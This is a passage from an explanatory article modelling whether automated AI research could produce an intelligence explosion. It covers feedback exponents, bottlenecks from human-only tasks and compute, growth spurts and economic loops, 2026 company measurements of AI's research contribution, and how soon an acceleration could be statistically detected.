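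- **Efficiency.** Each chip does more work on the tasks that AI can already do. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta).

The next table gives research output in this model as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone, using Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ. Each row has a different amount of AI labour relative to the human workforce.

| AI labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
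|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the human workforce | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 times as large | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 times as large | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

Adding AI labour without automating more tasks soon stops helping. When AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited AI workforce raises output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that improve slowly come to make up most of the total cost. If σ were zero, output could only double, which is the limit under Amdahl's law.

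Automating more tasks without adding AI labour fails for a different reason. If the chips can do only as much work as the human staff, total output can't exceed twice the original level, whether AI can do half the tasks or nearly all of them. Further automation just spreads the same chips over more tasks. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, the growth rate falls when the workforce of people and machines is fixed.

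Research output therefore has two upper limits. One is the total supply of labour, human and AI, which eventually rises by η% for each 1% rise in A. The other is the most that people allow when AI labour is unlimited. It equals the output of the human workforce divided by the human-only share raised to the power 1/(1−σ), and it rises by μ/(1−σ)%. In the long run output follows whichever limit rises more slowly, so the feedback exponent is

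p = 1 + λ × min(η, μ/(1−σ)) − β

If η is 1 and automation spreads quickly, this is the earlier formula, p = 1 + λ − β. For p to exceed 1, both of these ratios have to exceed 1:

- efficiency returns = λη/β
- capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Each ratio is the number of times one of the limits doubles when cumulative research doubles. A very high value for one ratio can't make up for a value below 1 in the other, because once research output reaches the slower-growing limit, raising the other limit doesn't increase output.

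In this model, the share of the work that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and growth can still become singular. A reader asked Lambert whether the limit in Amdahl's law is permanent. On Tadepalli's assumptions, there is always a limit, but it rises as the human-only share shrinks, and whether an explosion happens depends on how fast it rises.

### Estimating the two returns

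Like earlier estimates of r, both returns are ratios of growth rates. The denominator in both is the growth rate of research staff, which Tadepalli puts at about 2.4-fold a year (0.86 in natural logarithms).

The efficiency measure that matters here is the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, because it determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. One estimate, based on the prices of openly available models, is that this requirement fell 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. The data cover few models and a short period, so Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency. Those are annual gains of 2.7-fold for language models, 2.5-fold for image recognition, and about 9% for improvements that work equally well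 in small and large systems.

The weighted average is 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold. Dividing it by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The weights determine whether the central estimate is above or below 1. Using only running costs would give 1.36, and using only the three training estimates would give 0.78. Leaving out the 9% figure but keeping half the weight on running costs would give 1.24.

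The automated share is harder to measure, because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The calculation also depends on how research hours are spread over short and long tasks, which Tadepalli takes from the times that skilled people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks. Among the longer tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

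Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and excludes the rest, which came from computing power, because the model holds computing power fixed. On these figures, software progress alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69% a year, more than the roughly 28% needed for an explosion. The capability returns are 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), so each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit that people impose about elevenfold.

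This estimate is less secure than it looks. The 60% figure comes from 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. The capability returns fall to about 1.4 if Tadepalli's method starts from one hour instead of four, or if σ is zero, meaning that tasks cannot replace each other at all. The returns stay above the threshold with either change alone, but fall below it, to about 0.5, with both.

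METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much research lacks. Task length is an imperfect guide to what AI can do in research. A scientist may need only a minute to decide which of two experiments to run, so that decision counts as automated under the calibration. If AI lacks this kind of judgment, as Lambert argues, the human-only share may be shrinking more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

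### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli drew random values for six inputs 200,000 times to see how their uncertainties combine. Three of the inputs were the growth rates of efficiency, research staff and the time horizon. The other three were software's share of horizon growth, the spread of task lengths, and σ.

| | Efficiency returns above 1 | Efficiency returns below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns above 1 | 49% | 37% |
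| Capability returns below 1 | 7% | 7% |

The model explodes only when both returns exceed 1, which happened in 49% of the draws. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% and capability returns in 85%, so counting either one alone would overstate how often the model explodes. The median capability return was 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, mainly because the ranges for σ and for the spread of task lengths extend further below their central values than above them.

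The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would give a different share. The inputs come from different periods, with staff growth measured from late 2022 and running costs from April 2024 to November 2025. The simulation also assumes the model is right. The model would treat AI that became much better than any person at choosing research directions as only more efficient at that task, so it may miss one route to an explosion. It also leaves out computing power for experiments, and a shortage of that could stop an explosion even when both returns are high.

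Comparing the two returns with each other depends less on the exact threshold. Efficiency returns were lower in 80% of draws, so if something in this model prevents an explosion, it is more likely to be slow growth in the AI workforce than tasks that only people can do. Many sceptics expect those tasks to be the more likely obstacle.

The growth rate of efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the variance in whether the loop explodes, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The loop exploded in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

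Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow AI progress should therefore target efficiency before capability. In the model, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion at the central estimate. But at the top of the interval the cut would have to be 60%, so a regulator could not set such a limit without far better measurements.

### Running experiments on a fixed stock of chips

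AI systems might be able to do every task in AI research and still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. Their model assumes that AI can do everything human researchers do and that the number of chips is fixed. Under these assumptions, whether an intelligence explosion can happen depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

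| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β is below 0 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β |
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power in research. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar r > 1. Ho and Whitfill assumed that σ is exactly 1 when they lowered their estimates of r by two thirds. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and the growth rate can keep rising only if each discovery makes the next one easier. If discoveries did that, even a fixed team of people would produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

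The estimate of σ is based on the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. The data are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and researchers are substitutes.

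In the simplest version of the analysis, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of computing power, a company would use about six times as much computing power per researcher. Labour and computing power would be good substitutes, so a fixed stock of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion.

The other version counts experiments close to the size of a leading model's training run. Davidson and Houlden pointed out that these runs have grown along with computing power. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because leading models grew faster than computing power became cheaper. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

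Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. The high estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power. One alternative calculation lowers the estimate to 0.89, which would make labour and computing power complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow research effort to rise about 270-fold, so whether σ is just above or just below 1 matters less in practice than the conditions above suggest.

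The low estimate has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

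Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A randomised trial that varied researchers' computing budgets would be expensive, so they propose running it with AI systems that do research instead of with people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

The disagreement is about how much AI researchers could learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. A fixed advantage like this would speed up research without changing the condition for an explosion. But if AI kept getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests, the same chips could run more and more useful experiments as AI improved, so a fixed stock of chips would no longer impose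 a fixed limit on research.

### Growth spurts

The bottleneck may also lie inside the AI system. Training a model involves many algorithms, and AI may be much better at improving some of them than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that people or programs can check using few resources, such as making a model run faster, and least with those that take many resources to check, such as new model designs. They argue that this unevenness would probably cause "growth spurts".

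Suppose a system has two necessary parts and their computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only the second part. At first that part uses 99% of the computing power, so improving it helps almost as much as improving the whole system. Research speed is proportional to A, λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2. Overall efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a month.

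| Month | Gain in the second part | Overall efficiency | Second part's share of cost | Growth rate of overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 99% | 10% a month |
| 14 | 10-fold | 9 | 91% | 27% |
| 17 | 33-fold | 25 | 75% | 33% |
| 19 | 100-fold | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 25 | 1,000-fold | 91 | 9% | 2.6% |
| 39 | 10,000-fold | 99 | 1% | 0.1% |

For 17 months the acceleration sustains itself, and the growth rate more than triples with no extra people or chips. But each improvement to the second part also reduces that part's share of the cost, so the next improvement matters less. The growth rate peaks when that share has fallen to 75%. Overall efficiency can never exceed 100, because the first part still costs as much as it did at the start.

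If AI could improve the whole system, the same parameters would give p = 1.5 and efficiency would become infinite at month 20. In month 14 the two loops would still look similar, with efficiency at about 9 in one and 10.5 in the other. Someone who measured r at that point would find good evidence of an explosion in both. To tell them apart, they would need to know which parts of the system AI was improving and how much of the total cost the other parts made up.

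A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room to improve. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations already use 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Acceleration could resume after a spurt ends if AI learned to improve the part that held the system back.

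### More chips and a larger economy

The number of available chips is fixed only over short periods. Better AI systems bring in more money, and AI companies spend much of it on chips. AI could also help design chips and build the factories that make them.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such connections as a network of research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when faster chips help people who write software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if these two feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

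The threshold therefore applies to the sum of several loops, not to the software loop alone. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to write the condition with three terms, one for the return from the software loop with chips fixed, one for spending extra output on larger training runs and more data, and one for spending it on computing power for research. Acceleration requires the three to sum to more than 1.

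Suppose β is 0.5, and a 1% improvement in AI systems speeds up software progress by 0.3%. With a fixed stock of chips, the return is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which is below the threshold of 1, so the loop slows down. Suppose also that the same 1% improvement raises economic output by y%, and that spending on chips rises in step. If 1% more computing power for training makes AI systems 1% better, the training loop adds y to the return. If 1% more computing power for research speeds up progress by 0.5%, the research loop adds another y. The total is 0.6 + 2y, so the loop accelerates if y is above 0.2. When the software loop is already close to the threshold, even a weak link between AI and the economy can be enough to make the loop accelerate.

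Output in this condition can mean the revenue of the whole economy or of one company. The loop already operates within AI companies, since those with more revenue can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that these companies' revenue grows about threefold a year, but note that investors supply most of the money the companies spend. For now, the loop therefore depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on its actual earnings.

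Including the economy makes an explosion more likely but also slower. Forethought argued that the first systems able to automate AI development fully might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Most of the economy could still rely on people at that point. Shortages of electricity or capital could slow the growth of computing power well before then.

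Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. They reason, much as Tadepalli does, that tasks AI cannot yet do limit growth at any given moment, but that the limit rises as the number of such tasks shrinks. This reasoning does not apply if there is some essential task that AI can never do.

The economic loops can fail to start even when the software loop is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. If only the narrow abilities improved, output would barely rise and y would be close to zero, leaving only the software term in the sum.

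More chips would not necessarily remove the shortage of experiments either. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis that counts near-frontier experiments, the number a company can run depends on the ratio of its research computing power to the size of its largest training run. A company that doubled both would run the same number of these experiments as before. To run more, it would have to put a growing share of its chips into research and let its largest models grow more slowly than its total computing power.

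## How strong the loop was measured to be in 2026

In 2026 AI companies reported that AI was doing much more of their research, and their models were improving quickly. But the companies' staff and computing power were also growing fast, and an acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without that growth. To find out whether the loop is past its tipping point, researchers have to measure the strength of the feedback separately from the speed of progress.

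### Speed and feedback

The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, has the equation:

dx/dt = b × f(x) × e^Φ

x is the natural logarithm of capability, so dx/dt is capability's growth rate. Burtsev measures capability by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. b is the baseline research rate, f(x) is the falling productivity of direct work, and e^Φ is the feedback from AI. The feedback depends on capability some months earlier, because an improvement must go through testing and training before it helps with research.

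Let g be the rate at which Φ rises with x, and h the rate at which the logarithm of f falls. Burtsev calls g/h the recursive reproduction number. When it is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, as a disease spreads when each case causes more than one other. If g and h are constant and nothing delays the feedback, the equation is the power law with p = 1 + g − h. In Jones's notation g is λ and h is β, so the reproduction number equals r, the returns to research.

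Burtsev simulated five paths towards a fixed ceiling, with feedback that takes six months. In the simulations, AI's help becomes more effective as capability rises, because more of it survives testing and deployment, but improvements get much harder near the ceiling.

| Strength of AI's help | Highest g/h | Years to halfway | Years to 80% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74 |
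| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Burtsev chose the strengths to produce different kinds of path, not to match any data. At a strength of 3, just above the threshold, g/h exceeds 1 only between about 11% and 30% of the way to the ceiling. Over that stretch the growth rate rises by only about 2%, even without the six-month delay, so an observer would see steady growth and no take-off. The feedback still has a large effect, because without it the growth rate would have fallen by 38% over the same stretch.

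Progress can also be fast well below the threshold. With four times the baseline research rate, the loop with a strength of 0.5 would get halfway in less than six years, even though its reproduction number never rises above 0.18. The loop that crosses the threshold takes more than twice as long.

The delay makes a weak acceleration even harder to see. Suppose efficiency triples every year, h is 1 and the feedback takes six months. If a lucky discovery puts a developer slightly ahead of where it would have been, that lead doubles in about ten years when g/h is 1.1 and in about 15 months when g/h is 2. With g/h at 2, more staff and chips could shorten the doubling time towards six months but not below it, because each round of feedback would still take that long.

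### The value of one more index point

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the real loop's strength in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the returns to research, or how much efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort;
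- the rise in the index for a given improvement in efficiency;
- the increase in research effort from each extra point on the index.

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the efficiency of training language models grows about threefold a year, and that research staff and computing power for experiments grow at about the same rate. They therefore put the returns to research, the ratio of these growth rates, at 1.

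The second number comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. The index rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). Cunningham and colleagues assumed that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power.

They had almost no evidence for the third number, so they calculated that it would have to be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%. In other words, the roughly 4.5 points gained by doubling efficiency have to double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

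To see whether this was plausible, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies then had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey for the system card (a safety and capability report) of the model Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, or about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

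### How far to trust the 9% and the 15%

The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. The survey that produced it accompanied one model, but the 16-point gap ends at a different one. The gain also applies to tasks that people do. Research depends on computing power too, so total research effort would have risen by less. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point.

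These problems suggest that the true average was below 9%, which strengthens the conclusion. But the threshold is uncertain as well. If research effort grows threefold a year, the required gain per point depends on efficiency as follows:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns to research | Required gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
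| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

All four growth rates come from published estimates. The highest covers all software progress, including improvements made after the main training run. If that rate is right, the threshold is below 9%, and even feedback at this roughly estimated level would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

An error in the estimated growth of research effort would probably push the threshold the other way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they did not know how much of total spending it represented and because their efficiency figure dates from 2024. If research effort were growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the returns to research would be about 0.7 and the threshold about 22%.

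The assumption that efficiency and computing power are interchangeable may be wrong too, because new training methods have helped large models more than small ones. But developers may have found such methods because they kept building larger computers. If their supply of computing power were fixed, they might look for methods that suit small training runs.

The effect of an index point can also be estimated from what companies spend. Improving each AI researcher by one point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. The effect on total research effort is this figure multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. If the share were 10%, each point would add only 1.5% to 3%. If a point is worth 30% more copies, the share would have to be about half to reach the threshold. If it is worth only 15% more, even spending the entire budget on AI researchers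 would not quite be enough. No company publishes its share, and the 15% to 30% range is based on a 2023 study of older models.

### Signs that the feedback is getting stronger

The productivity gain per point may be much higher for the latest models than the 9% average since February 2025. If the first ten points raised productivity by half and the last six brought it to four times its starting level, the recent gain would be about 16% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to rise with capability, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

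Anthropic has also compared its models' judgment with that of its researchers in cases where the two disagreed about research decisions. This comparison tests judgment, which sceptics doubt AI has, rather than coding speed. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI's rapidly growing use of AI coding systems also suggests that the company finds them increasingly valuable, though it doesn't show how much faster research became.

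By contrast, an experiment by METR suggests that spending on AI labour can reach diminishing returns much sooner than spending on people. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found some cheap improvements early on, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, on a task that people had already worked on extensively.

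Capability can rise without the loop getting stronger, which matters for the calibration. If each new model makes the easy improvements faster but stops at the same point, the effect of an extra index point will eventually fall. Chan and colleagues still think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level. The share was under 1% in February 2026, and Chan and colleagues put it at 1% in March and 26% in August. The index is self-reported, and even the ratings of the work came from Anthropic's own models.

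The rise is striking, but the share of work doesn't measure how fast research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude finished it instantly, with everything else unchanged, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to check its work. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

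Anthropic's figures for code have the same limitation. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, particularly when AI makes long programs easy to write.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human employee in its research organisation. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the organisation would have had the labour of about four times its human workforce. If it were worth a tenth as much, the agents would have added only 31% to the human labour. OpenAI acknowledges that computing power grew over the same period and that people still steer the work, so the figures do not isolate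 the effect of AI.

In tests of individual skills, the best models often beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's results on real research tasks have stayed flat.

If AI had greatly sped up software progress, the effect should also appear in the Epoch index. With efficiency growing threefold a year and training computing power growing four- to fivefold, the 6.5-point figure implies that the index would rise 16 to 18 points a year without any acceleration. Epoch puts the trend from September 2024 to September 2026 at about 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is too close to the trend to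 count as a clear acceleration, especially since it depends on just two models.

If the pace of software progress doubled, the index would rise by about seven more points a year, enough to notice after a year or so. The index therefore gives some evidence against a large speed-up through the summer of 2026. This evidence is weaker for the most recent months, because companies use new systems internally before they release them.

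Data from a single company could also miss part of the feedback. In Burtsev's model, companies learn from each other's improvements and use each other's tools. Suppose three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.25 from each of the other two. A measurement inside any one company would give 0.6, which is below the threshold for acceleration, but the reproduction number for the three together is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1, which is above it.

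### What a finite record can show

Better measurements would not settle the long-run outcome, because on Ord's analysis no finite record can confirm or rule out a singularity by itself. Suppose p is 0.9 until capability has risen a hundredfold and 1.1 from then on. With initial growth of 100% a year, the slowing phase lasts almost six years, and capability becomes infinite about sixteen years after that. If the order is reversed, the first hundredfold rise looks explosive, but no singularity follows.

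Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall a failed forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Li and colleagues address the easier question of how soon an observer could distinguish an accelerating loop from steady exponential growth. In their model, every improvement raises capability by the same percentage but arrives after a random wait. The average arrival rate is constant if the parameter p is 1 and rises with capability if p is above 1. They took p = 1.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months from Chan and colleagues, as an illustration, not a forecast.

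The observer counts a fixed number of improvements, then uses the times between them to make a single decision about which kind of growth is real. The next table shows how many improvements the observer needs to keep the chance of error at 5% or less, whichever kind is real.

| Gain per improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until decision | Rise in capability by then | Average months left until infinity |
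|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6-fold | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 17-fold | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 512-fold | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 100,000-fold | 0.3 |

The size of the improvements matters because the randomness in the waits between them averages out only over many waits. If progress comes in small steps, the observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left. If it comes in a few large breakthroughs, the growth rate has already risen more than tenfold by the time the observer can recognise the acceleration.

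Suppose each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a small amount s. After n improvements the total rise is ns, and the evidence from each wait between improvements grows with the square of the rise so far. The total evidence therefore grows roughly as s²n³, and the number of improvements needed to detect the acceleration is proportional to s^(−2/3). An acceleration one eighth as strong takes four times as many improvements to detect.

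Detection takes much longer when the exponent is closer to 1. If p is 1.05, Davidson and Houlden's median starting value, and each improvement adds 1%, the formula gives about 510 improvements before detection, spread over 29 months. By then, capability would have risen about 160-fold, but the growth rate would be only 29% higher than at the start.

### Why real observers would do worse

Li and colleagues deliberately made the test easy. Their observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows the starting rate exactly, and knows how strong any acceleration would be. Any acceleration also begins with the first recorded improvement. They calculate, but have not proved, that an observer who did not know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would guarantee a reliable test.

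Repeating the test after every new improvement would raise more false alarms than the 5% figure allows. A real acceleration might also begin at an unknown time, after years of steady growth. The model leaves out changes in computing power, which could make improvements arrive faster without any stronger feedback from AI.

Even counting discoveries is difficult. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had written. The company grouped them into 372 families of related results, and only some came with proofs that a computer could check. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. The total could therefore be 722, 719 or 372, and none of these figures measures how many of the results helped anyone build better AI.

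An observer with more information could do better than the table suggests. Companies know which improvements went into each model and could test how much AI contributed to them. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast training efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Burtsev would also measure how much of AI's research output survives testing and training, and whether each gain in research ability makes the next one easier. With these data, observers could measure the feedback directly instead of waiting for its effect on the speed of progress.

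Even if we knew that an explosion had begun, its date would remain uncertain. In Li and colleagues' model, when each improvement is a doubling, the average time left is 4.2 times the current doubling time, but the 90% range runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times. This relative uncertainty stays the same however close the explosion is. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes a year to prepare would have to be started while the doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The loop in their illustration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even if preparation began on the first day, the response would be ready in time in only 86% of cases.
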